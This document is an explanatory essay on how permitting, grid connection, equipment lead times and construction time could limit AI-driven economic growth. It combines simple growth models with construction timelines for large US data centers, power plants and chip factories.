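# Permits, Lawsuits and Construction Delays as Limits on AI-Driven Growth

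## What could slow AI's effect on the physical economy?

Before a factory, power plant or data center can run, public authorities have to approve it, a utility usually has to connect it to the grid, and contractors have to build it. AI systems now do much of the earlier design work quickly, but approval, connection and construction still depend on public hearings, equipment deliveries and building crews. The time these steps take may determine how soon AI changes the physical economy.

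Chips show how wide the gap between designing something and building it can be. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, that turned a 219-word brief into the full layout of a small processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the design performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware design, cites a follow-up in which the agent designed an accelerator, a chip for running AI models, in 80 hours.

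A chip factory takes far longer. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, announced a plant in Clay, New York, on October 4, 2022, according to the business journal CNYBJ. Micron (2026) reports that it broke ground there in January 2026 and poured the first concrete on July 9. The company expects the first wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in 2030, more than seven years after the announcement, according to the local news report *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026). The comparison is loose because the Clay plant will make memory, not processors, and an existing factory could presumably make the agent's chip much sooner. But once the existing factories are full, making more chips will require building more plants like the one in Clay.

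### Why explosive growth needs more than software

The gap matters most to forecasts of explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times faster than today, or roughly 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this more exactly as world output in a year, adjusted for inflation, exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count. In a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu also requires growth at ten times today's rate to last at least a decade (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection*).

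World output covers everything that people buy, so growth on this scale would mean huge increases in food, energy and housing, as AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, points out. Some arithmetic shows why software could not carry it alone. Total growth is roughly the growth of each sector weighted by its share of the economy:

growth = (software's share × software growth) + (the rest's share × growth of the rest)

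Software spending is about 2% of US GDP, according to the Stanford economist Chad Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). If that share held worldwide and everything else grew at 3% a year, doubling software output in a year would bring total growth to only about 5%. For total growth to reach 30%, software output would have to grow by about 1,350% in one year. Sustaining that pace would require similar growth in later years, even as software's share of the economy probably shrank. Clancy argues that a sector that becomes very cheap stops accounting for much of GDP unless demand for it expands dramatically.

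In a more extreme thought experiment by Jones, infinite software would make the US about 2% richer. Jones argues that output is limited by "weak links". For example, a phone company has to design, manufacture, market and sell its phones, so perfect design adds little if the factory cannot make more of them.

Software is only a small part of what AI can do. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, and raises GDP by 19%. Even if that gain came all at once, it would be less than one year of explosive growth.

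Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks attract investment. When knowledge work becomes cheap, manufacturing and construction become relatively expensive, so investors turn to automating them. That seems plausible, but the growth would then depend on new factories, power plants and data centers, each of which needs a site, approvals, electricity and a construction crew.

### One data center, from land to operation

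Suppose a developer wants to build a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center in the United States. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures power, the rate at which the site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously uses 1 GWh every hour, or 8,760 GWh a year. Seattle uses about 9,000 GWh a year, so it draws about 1 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

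The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the industry sizes data centers by power rather than floor area. Power is also harder to supply. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still lack the plants or lines to serve one more gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of August.

A data center developer first needs a large plot of land. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, covers 875 acres. The developer also needs easements, which are permanent rights to run power lines, water mains and fiber-optic cables across other people's property. Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* warns that easements can be slow to obtain, particularly where rival developers want the same routes.

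The next step is zoning, the local rules on what an owner may do with a piece of land. Large campuses typically need a rezoning or a special use approval, according to DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026). These approvals are discretionary, meaning officials weigh the application and may reject it, whereas for an ordinary building permit they mostly check plans against written standards. A more detailed site review follows. It usually covers subjects such as traffic, stormwater, landscaping and noise, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*.

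The project may also need an environmental review, a study of its effects that the law requires before an authority can approve it. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* explains that NEPA requires federal agencies to evaluate the effects of their own proposed actions, so a private project can come under the act when it depends on a federal permit or federal money. Separately, a gigawatt site may need a major federal air permit because of the large bank of diesel generators it keeps in case the grid fails. Epoch AI estimates that running them for just a few hours could reach the pollution threshold for that permit.

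Meanwhile the developer has to secure electricity. The site is a large load, a customer that draws enough power to need its own grid study. FERC, the federal energy regulator, generally sets the threshold at 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of what this site would draw. The local utility usually files the connection request, according to the energy research group RMI. The request enters an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator or utility to study and approve their connection. (Grid operators, such as PJM in the eastern US and ERCOT in Texas, run regional transmission networks.) Engineers then model whether the existing lines and transformers could carry the extra demand, even if another part of the network failed, and work out which upgrades the connection would require.

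Some developers avoid part of this wait by generating power at the data center, with or without a grid connection. The Abilene site, for example, was to start on its own natural gas plant and connect to the grid later.

A data center also needs transformers to step the voltage down, switchgear to isolate faults, chillers, generators and computers. Each has a lead time, the wait between order and delivery. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports that shortages of transformers and high-voltage equipment lengthen delays and raise costs. A developer can order equipment before the permits arrive, but then risks owning very expensive transformers without a site to install them on.

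Construction crews level the ground, pour foundations, and put up the computer halls, the cooling plant and a substation. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The utility also has to build its own lines and substations outside the site, often with different contractors.

The last stage of building a data center is commissioning, when specialists test the power, cooling and backup systems under load. A shortage of these specialists can add months, according to Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction*. Large campuses tend to open one building at a time, so a "1 GW data center" in the news may draw only a fraction of that power for a long while.

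### Which delay sets the finishing date

Many of these steps run side by side, so adding up their lengths gives the wrong answer. Take some invented numbers. Zoning and permits need 12 months and the building another 18. The grid study needs 12 months and the upgrades another 30. Final testing takes 3 months and cannot start until both the building and the power are ready. The site then opens after

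max(12 + 18, 12 + 30) + 3 = 45 months.

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's finishing date. Here it runs through the grid study, the upgrades and the testing, and the finished building stands without power for a year. An AI system that cut permitting from 12 months to 2 by writing flawless applications would therefore not bring the opening forward. Taking 6 months off the grid upgrades would bring it forward by 6 months. Taking off 20 would bring it forward by only 12, because the building would then be the last part to be finished.

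Economists use a related idea, the binding constraint, which is the one limit whose removal would speed up a project or an economy now. Removing any other limit would have no immediate effect. For the imagined site, the binding constraint is the grid connection. For the economy, it may be something that doesn't appear in any one project's schedule, such as the number of transformers manufacturers can make in a year. One developer can pay to move up the waiting list for transformers, but another then moves down, and the country gets no more data centers.

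Real schedules have more steps that depend on one another than this example does. Foley & Lardner expects that a developer will usually need contracted, deliverable power before signing a lease and closing the construction loan. In that case, a late answer from the utility also delays the loan, and therefore construction.

Krishna and colleagues raise the same problem within chip design. They cite Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job shortens the whole by no more than the time that part used to take. They therefore insist that an agent should handle the entire design process. The law also applies beyond design, because a factory still has to make the chip after the layout is finished.

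Besiroglu objects that a richer and more automated economy could do much more in parallel, for instance by launching tens or hundreds of test rockets at once instead of one a year. This would help where steps are independent, but much less on a critical path, where each step has to wait for the one before it. Adding a second construction crew, for example, does not allow the roof to go on before the walls are built.

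### Delay, cost and refusal

People who say that permits or the grid are "blocking" AI may mean a delay, an added cost, a refusal or a cap. A delay means the same project is built later. An added cost makes the project more expensive without postponing it, so some developers pay and others give up. A refusal ends the project at that site, and a cap limits the project's size no matter how long the developer waits.

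In October 2025, the US Department of Energy proposed a rule that would add to costs by making large electricity users pay for 100% of the network upgrades they cause, according to the law firm White & Case. A company about to fill a building with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips may readily accept that cost. A moratorium, a temporary official halt to new approvals, causes delay. Texas had one in effect in August 2026, when Utility Dive reported a pause on new data center connections while ERCOT carried out an audit for the governor. An air permit can act as a cap by limiting how many hours a year generators may run.

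In practice, delays, added costs and refusals often turn into one another. A developer who installs gas turbines to avoid the queue for a grid connection pays more to avoid a delay. A moratorium that officials keep renewing is effectively a refusal. When one county refuses a data center and the next county accepts it, the first developer's project has been refused, but construction in the country as a whole has only been delayed.

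A delay postpones output and, under some conditions, also slows growth, while a cap that held everywhere could keep output down permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu use this distinction when they accept that regulating AI may delay its economic impact but consider it unlikely to block explosive growth.

### Legal and physical delays

A legal delay lasts until someone with authority makes a decision, such as a county board's vote, an agency's permit or a judge's ruling, while a physical delay lasts until, for example, a transformer or substation is built or an electrician is trained. The physical delay is the wait that would remain if every authority gave its approval immediately.

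Governments can in principle end a legal delay by changing a rule, though Clancy expects such changes to go through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking." Money and better methods can shorten physical delays, but new transformer factories also take time to build. Grid connection involves both kinds of delay, because rules set the order of the queue and the study procedure, while the new line has to be physically built.

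Micron's New York chip factory shows how hard it can be to separate permit delays from slow construction. Micron originally planned to start construction in 2024, according to Converge Digest. New York regulators did not approve the plant's two-mile power line until October 16, 2025, as ENR reported, and nine state environmental permits followed on December 12, according to ConstructConnect. The federal environmental review ended four days later, according to NIST, and Micron broke ground the next month. This sequence strongly suggests that approvals delayed the start. But when Micron moved the planned opening from 2028 to 2030, it cited how long new chip factories take to build in the United States and did not mention permits, as Construction Dive reported.

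Even with its main approvals, Micron's plant needs at least four years from groundbreaking to first wafers. If every authority had approved the plant on the day it was announced in 2022, the first wafers would still have been unlikely before late 2026. They would probably have come later, because Micron spent part of the wait designing the site.

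## How does a construction delay change the rate of growth?

Suppose a factory takes 60 months from the first sketch to opening: 12 for design, 24 for permits and a grid connection, and 24 for construction. If AI cuts design time by 90%, to 1.2 months, and each stage has to wait for the one before, the factory opens after 49.2 months, 18% sooner. Instant design would save only another 1.2 months. If design runs alongside a longer stage instead, speeding it up doesn't bring the opening forward.

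A construction delay does more damage to a growing economy than to a single project, because some of a factory's output pays for more factories. When one factory opens late, the investment it would have funded is delayed too.

### Growth when new capital takes years to build

Economists use "capital" to mean the factories, power plants, machines and data centers that produce other things. Suppose output is proportional to the capital at work, and investors put a fixed share of output into new capital. If each dollar of capital at work yields 15 cents of output a year and investors reinvest a fifth of that, capital grows by 3% a year. This rate, b, is how fast capital would grow if it started working as soon as someone paid for it.

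Now let new capital take L years to start working. Investors paid for whatever opens today L years ago, out of the smaller output of that time. If K(t) is the capital at work in year t, the amount added per year is

K′(t) = b × K(t − L).

Suppose capital grows at a steady rate g, so that K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718, the base of continuous compounding. Then the yearly addition K′(t) equals g × K(t), and the capital at work L years ago was K(t) × e^(−gL). Putting both into the equation gives

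g × K(t) = b × K(t) × e^(−gL),

and dividing both sides by K(t) leaves

g = b × e^(−gL).

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, it is easiest to find by trial. For b = 30% and L = 5, a guess of g = 14.5% gives e^(−0.725), or about 0.484, and 30% × 0.484 is about 14.5%, which matches the guess.

The figures below only illustrate the equation. They are not forecasts, and they ignore depreciation, the wearing out of old capital.

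| Growth without delay (b) | Growth with a 2-year delay | Growth with a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 26.5% |

A five-year construction delay barely affects growth in the slow economy but removes almost three quarters of it in the fastest one. Five years ago, when investors paid for the capital that is opening now, the economy was smaller. It was 88% of its present size if it grew at 2.6% a year, but only 27% if it grew at 26.5%. In the fastest economy, the capital opening now is therefore much less than the economy could now afford.

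No fixed delay brings growth to zero, because the penalty e^(−gL) eases as growth slows. With a five-year delay, an economy that hardly grew would have been nearly as large five years ago as it is today, so it would open nearly as much capital as it would with no delay.

A delay makes very fast growth extremely hard to reach. When L is 5 years, doubling b from 100% to 200% raises growth only from 26.5% to about 35%. Growth of 100% would require a b of around 14,800%. Shortening the delay helps more, but only to the extent that it shortens the whole chain. The 90% cut in design time reduces L from 5 years to 4.1, which raises growth from 14.5% to 15.7% when b is 30%.

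These rates compound continuously, so growth of 26.5% raises output by about 30% in a year. An economy with b = 100% and a five-year delay would therefore just about qualify for explosive growth. With a two-year delay, b = 44% would be enough.

### What the equation leaves out

Delays reduce growth more when capital depreciates, because old capital keeps wearing out while its replacement is under construction. In the growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), investment is 20% of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment therefore adds 8% to the capital stock each year and depreciation removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3%. If new capital took five years to start working, growth would fall to about 2.2%, compared with 2.6% in the table.

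The timing of payments has the opposite effect. The equation assumes that investors pay all the money on the first day, but a real developer spends relatively little on drawings and permit applications, then much more on concrete, transformers and chips. Fernández and Ruiz show in *Time-to build, growth and welfare* that the long-run growth rate in a model of this type depends on how investors spread the financing over the life of a project. If most of the money for the 60-month factory is spent in the last two years, the two-year column is probably the better guide.

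That only works if developers start the paperwork well before they have the money. In an economy growing at 20%, they would have to apply today for about 80% more capacity than the economy can currently pay for, and agencies and utilities would have to take those applications seriously. Utilities have particular reason to be wary of requests for projects that may never be built. Still, the five-year column looks close to the worst case for a five-year project.

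Growth may also fluctuate before reaching its steady rate. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy of this kind has exactly one steady growth path and approaches it in oscillations. A burst of orders becomes a burst of new capital L years later, which pays for another burst of orders.

### What economists have used "time to build" for

The phrase "time to build" comes from research on recessions and booms, not on the long-run growth rate. Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, fitted a growth model to quarterly American data from after the Second World War. One of its crucial assumptions was that new capital takes more than one period to construct. In his Nobel lecture, *Quantitative Aggregate Theory*, Kydland (2004) asked how much of the economy's fluctuation would remain if changes in technology were the only disturbance.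 The model's first estimate was well over half, and Kydland reports that later work settled at around 70%.

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) tested a very similar model and got different results. The model left much of the variation in spending on structures and equipment unexplained. This is a problem for a theory about construction time, since structures and equipment are the things that take time to build.

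Kydland's lecture also lists new environmental regulations among the things that can change an economy's "technology level", meaning how much output it gets from given capital and labor. A model built that way represents stricter review as lower productivity, which resembles a lower b, and leaves the waiting time unchanged. This simplification matters little for an economy growing at 2% or 3%, as the table suggests, but it would miss most of the effect for one growing at 30%.

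More recently, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Schaal (2025), in *Echoes and Delays*, model how delays spread between industries that buy from each other when deliveries take time. In their model, time to build makes disturbances last considerably longer, and the effects differ greatly from sector to sector. They identify bottlenecks by multiplying a measure of how central a sector is as a supplier by a measure of how central it is as a buyer, so a sector that is central in only one role is less of a bottleneck. L for a data center or a power plant therefore depends partly on the delays of everyone who supplies the parts.

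### Delays, caps and added costs

Suppose authorities approve a fixed amount of new capital each year, however large the economy becomes. An economy with 100 units of capital and a cap of 30 new units a year grows by 30% in the first year. After ten years it has 400 units, so another 30 add only 7.5%. After 20 years growth is down to 4.3%. The cap turns exponential growth, where the yearly addition rises with the size of the economy, into linear growth, where the addition stays the same.

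A second economy starts at the same size, with no cap, b = 30% and a five-year delay, and is already growing at its steady rate of 14.5%. It grows more slowly than the capped economy at first, but becomes larger after about nine years and keeps pulling ahead. Over a long enough period, even a lenient cap reduces output more than a long delay does.

A delay can turn into a cap without any change in the law. Suppose an office can decide 100 applications a year and at first receives 100. If applications then grow by 30% a year while the staff stays the same, the backlog after five years is about 680 applications, and a new applicant faces a wait of nearly seven years. The wait will keep lengthening for as long as applications outnumber decisions. Treating L as fixed therefore means assuming that the agencies, utilities and equipment makers responsible for it all expand as fast as the economy.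 That is a big assumption under explosive growth, and anyone who uses the delay equation to argue that permits can't stop growth should defend it.

An added cost lowers b. If new rules make each unit of capital 25% more expensive, the same money buys 20% less capital, and b falls from 30% to 24%. Growth is slower but still exponential.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much it is worth paying to avoid a delay. Cutting L from five years to two leaves growth unchanged if costs rise by a factor of e^(3g), where g is growth under the five-year delay. For the slow economy in the table, this break-even increase is 8% per unit of capital. It rises to 55% with b = 30% and 122% with b = 100%. This may help explain why data center developers accept expensive on-site generation that developers of ordinary offices would not. It also suggests that the faster AI makes the economy grow, the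 more delays investors will pay to avoid, wherever the rules and the supply of equipment let them.

### Cognitive and physical work as weak links

So far the economy has had only one kind of input. AI may make cognitive work, such as design, analysis and programming, extremely abundant while physical work stays scarce. Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work, including the machines and buildings it requires, and suppose that

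output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P).

With C and P both at 1, output is 1. Doubling C raises output to 1.33, and multiplying C by ten raises it to 1.82. With unlimited C, the first term vanishes and output is 2, so an infinite supply of brilliant engineers would only double the economy's output.

After that, output can grow only as fast as P. The delay equation applies to P because P depends on things that have to be built. If physical capital has b = 30% and a five-year delay, unlimited cognitive work doubles output once, and growth then settles at 14.5%. A doubling spread over ten years adds about 7 percentage points to growth during those years and nothing later.

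Inputs like these are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Jones's "weak links" rest on this idea, and Conversable Economist adds that organizational and political change, which would include permits, can also be a weak link.

How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. At σ = 0 they need the inputs in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the easier the replacement. The formula above has σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti derive a general version: if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

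(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table applies it to two possible shares for cognitive work.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if cognitive work is a third of GDP | Output if it is half of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

The 19% gain that Conversable Economist reports for replacing all cognitive labor matches the row for σ = 0.2. With σ = 0.75, the same formula gives a gain of 700%, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI.

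Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7 by Young and by Oberfield and Raval. These estimates all concern replacing labor with capital, which Jones and Tonetti argue should be easier than replacing one task with another. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would presumably have shifted toward it as it got cheaper, and its share would have risen.

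It is decent evidence that σ was below 1 in the past. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the computers of 2000 could not do most of what an engineer does. A more direct attempt to answer the question used the pandemic, when office workers suddenly moved their work from the office to home. As *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes the result, a thousandfold increase in remote workers would raise output about 300-fold if σ were 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if σ were 0.5. The comment disputes both the theory and the data behind the estimate. Even if both were sound, a range of 1.5- to 300-fold would be too wide to settle much.

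### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The formula treats the physical side of the economy as fixed, but Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread to new tasks. Machines improve faster than people do, so growth comes mostly from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. In the model, automation also produces new ideas, which make more automation possible.

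If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones presents a faster version of the second scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

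The historical part relies on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improve in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow scenario takes its central parameter from that gap, so its exact growth rates deserve little weight, but the general logic of weak links doesn't depend on them.

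Human labor is the weak link in this model. The model leaves out construction time and adds new investment to the working capital stock immediately, so construction delays could slow growth below the simulated rates. If the 13% growth in the fast scenario came entirely from reinvested capital, a two-year delay would cut it to about 10.5% and a five-year delay to about 8.5%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because part of the growth comes from better ideas, some of which need no new buildings.

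A construction delay would also prevent output from becoming infinite at a finite date, because the capital that opens over the next L years can only come from the finite output of the past L years. Subwiki's *Long-run economic growth model* notes the same effect in a model that advances in separate time steps. If the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, output still grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date. The same goes for an economy with a construction delay. This has little practical importance, since an economy would run into other limits long before infinity.

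### What would break the result

The doubling limit fails if cognitive work can replace physical work. With σ = 2 instead of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in C would multiply output by about 30 instead of 1.98, and there would be no ceiling. It is hard to see how software could replace a transformer altogether, but partial substitution is much easier to imagine. Better designs might need less steel, and better scheduling might let one crane serve two building sites. If such improvements halved the physical work needed for each unit of output, the ceiling in the example would rise from 2 to 4. AI could keep raising the ceiling as long as there was waste left to remove.

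Robots would do more, because they would increase P directly. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical labor about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about full automation, arguing that the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks.

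Runaway growth may not require complete automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough.

Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, but ones more like limits on energy. Energy projects also take years to approve, connect and build. In the delay equation, capable robots would greatly raise b and probably shorten the construction part of L, but the 24 months for permits and connection could stay the same. If robots raised b from 30% to 100% and the delay remained at five years, growth would rise from 14.5% to 26.5%. If the delay also fell to two years, growth would reach 43%.

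## How long does it take to build data centers, power plants and factories?

The two-year and five-year delays used so far were assumptions. For large AI data centers, researchers can now measure the part of the delay after ground-breaking, because a construction site of several hundred acres is easy to see from space. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers this way. Together they have 15.1 GW of IT power, meaning power for the computers alone. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%.

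The table combines Epoch AI's timelines for six large American sites: Colossus 2, OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin and Meta Prometheus.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Months | IT power at first operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
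| New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | 398 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | 321 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | 369 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 | 42 | 76 MW |

Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the fastest of the six. It had a head start because xAI cleared land next to an existing building. The company's first Memphis site took only 122 days, but for that one xAI refitted a closed Electrolux factory, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*.

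Prometheus is the slowest, at 42 months, perhaps partly because Meta was in no hurry when it began clearing the land, before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI computing. Meta put its computers in weatherproof tents on later parts of the campus. A Meta tent project that broke ground in April 2025 was the fastest of the 138 American projects in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026).

A data center takes longer to reach a full gigawatt than to complete its first building. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power after 15 months, New Carlisle had 910 MW after 25, and Abilene had an estimated 824 MW after 29. Including cooling, all three were then above 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that each would reach 1 GW two to four months earlier than it did.

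SynMax, which sells satellite-based forecasts, found that the median build time for projects due in 2025 was five months shorter than its older baseline. It also found that large sites took no longer than small ones. The second finding is less reliable because large campuses made up 94% of the sample, leaving very few small projects for comparison.

### How far the dates can be trusted

Epoch AI starts counting at the first visible land clearing or construction. Low-resolution satellite images arrive roughly every three days, so in clear weather the start date should be off by days or weeks at most. It is harder to see when a building starts operating, so without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

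Companies also mean different things by "operational". Based on a Microsoft post, Epoch AI counts the first Wisconsin building as operational from April 16, 2026, but Microsoft did not confirm full operation until June 23 (Oladimeji, 2026).

The gigawatt dates also depend on an estimate of power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in the images, calculates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power the computers draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle added about 57 MW a month between June 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, overestimating its power by a factor of 1.4 would make the gigawatt date about five months too early.

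There is no official record to check data center construction times against. The federal government publishes a monthly list of power plants and their opening dates, but SynMax points out that nothing similar exists for data centers. Epoch AI's database also appears to contain at least one copying error, because its land-clearing entry for a site in New Jersey repeats the one for Abilene word for word.

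The choice of starting point can matter more than all of these errors. DataCenterNews US's *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction at New Carlisle in September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI counts 16 months for the same buildings because it starts from land clearing in February. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings, counted from the start of vertical construction.

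These figures leave out the time before construction starts. Going from land purchase to a finished data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. If construction takes two of those years, the other steps take more than two.

### Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories

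The split between waiting and building is quite different for most other large projects. The figures below are approximate, and those for the reactor, the transmission line and the chip factories come from single projects.

| Project | Before construction | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data center | 2 years or more in slow cases | 8 to 42 months to first operation |
| Solar farm | 3 to 4 years | 1 to 1.5 years |
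| Grid battery | 3 to 4 years | Under 1 year |
| Large gas plant | Up to 7 years for a newly ordered turbine | 2 to 3 years |
| Nuclear reactor (Vogtle 3, Georgia) | 5 years | 10 years |
| Long transmission line (SunZia, New Mexico to Arizona) | 15 years | About 3 years (planned) |
| Chip factory (TSMC, Arizona) | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Chip factory (Micron, New York) | 3 years | At least 4 years |

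The solar and battery rows start from a finding in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* series that a typical American power plant opening in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. Crews can build a solar farm in about a year, so most of those five years passed before construction began. Vogtle's owners applied for a license in 2008, poured the first reactor concrete in 2013 and opened the reactor in 2023. SunZia's developers applied to cross federal land in 2008 and began building in 2023.

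The gas figure is the longest turbine lead time Cleanview reports. The wait overlaps with construction, because a developer can pour foundations before the turbine arrives.

Faster construction would help some of these projects much more than others. If robots built SunZia in half the time, the project would still take more than 16 years. Halving the construction time of Vogtle 3 would have saved five years out of 15. For a data center, the benefit depends largely on where its power comes from, since the site can be ready years before a new power plant or transmission line.

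Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how large that gap can get. Contractors had finished three of its buildings by September 2026, 21 months after land clearing. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the campus will start operating at the end of 2028, when the utility expects to open two gas plants next door. If that projection is right, the gas plants determine when the campus can open.

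### What sets the pace on site

A data center's shell goes up quickly. Crews then spend longer installing cables, pipes, chillers, generators and switchgear, adding the racks of computers, and testing everything together. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the first building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete from above in September 2025, but the building didn't begin operating until almost seven months later.

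Developers have a strong reason to hurry this stage. Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If the chips lose their value over three years, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* assumes, leaving a gigawatt of installed chips idle wastes about $700 million a month. Overtime pay is small by comparison. At Abilene, thousands of people worked 24 hours a day on the first two buildings, according to Cleanview.

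**Skilled labor.** Dwarkesh Podcast reports that the Abilene workforce grew to more than 5,000 people. Meta expected a peak of 5,000 workers at Hyperion, according to Digital Watch's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape as Meta marks progress on Hyperion*. Dwarkesh Podcast scales the Abilene figure up to 417,000 workers for 100 GW and compares that with the country's 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

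Building all 100 GW at once would take that many workers. If the work were spread over five years and each site took two, about 40 GW would be under construction at any time, which would take about 170,000 people, or only 2% of construction workers. But if half of them had to be electricians, data centers would need a tenth of the country's electricians, concentrated in a few places.

Employers already report a tight labor market. In Georgia, data centers have increased competition for skilled workers and affected other building projects, according to a survey covered in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026). The staffing company Kelly Services, which has a business interest in the matter, sees an acute shortage and recommends hiring from telecommunications and utility grid operations, according to *Data center employers face acute shortage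 of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026). Taking workers from utilities could easily backfire, because data centers also need utilities to connect them.

**Transformers and switchgear.** Most critical electrical equipment still has a lead time of more than a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years. Even one small part can hold up everything. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for certain bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage.

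More factories will help, but slowly. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

These lead times are longer than the whole construction period at the fastest sites. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to operation in under eight months, so xAI must have ordered its equipment well beforehand, taken over another buyer's order or found a supplier with stock. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan. They also say that large technology companies order transformers and switchgear while a project is still being planned, and that buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue.

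A long lead time therefore delays newcomers much more than established companies, and until the new factories open it also limits the total.

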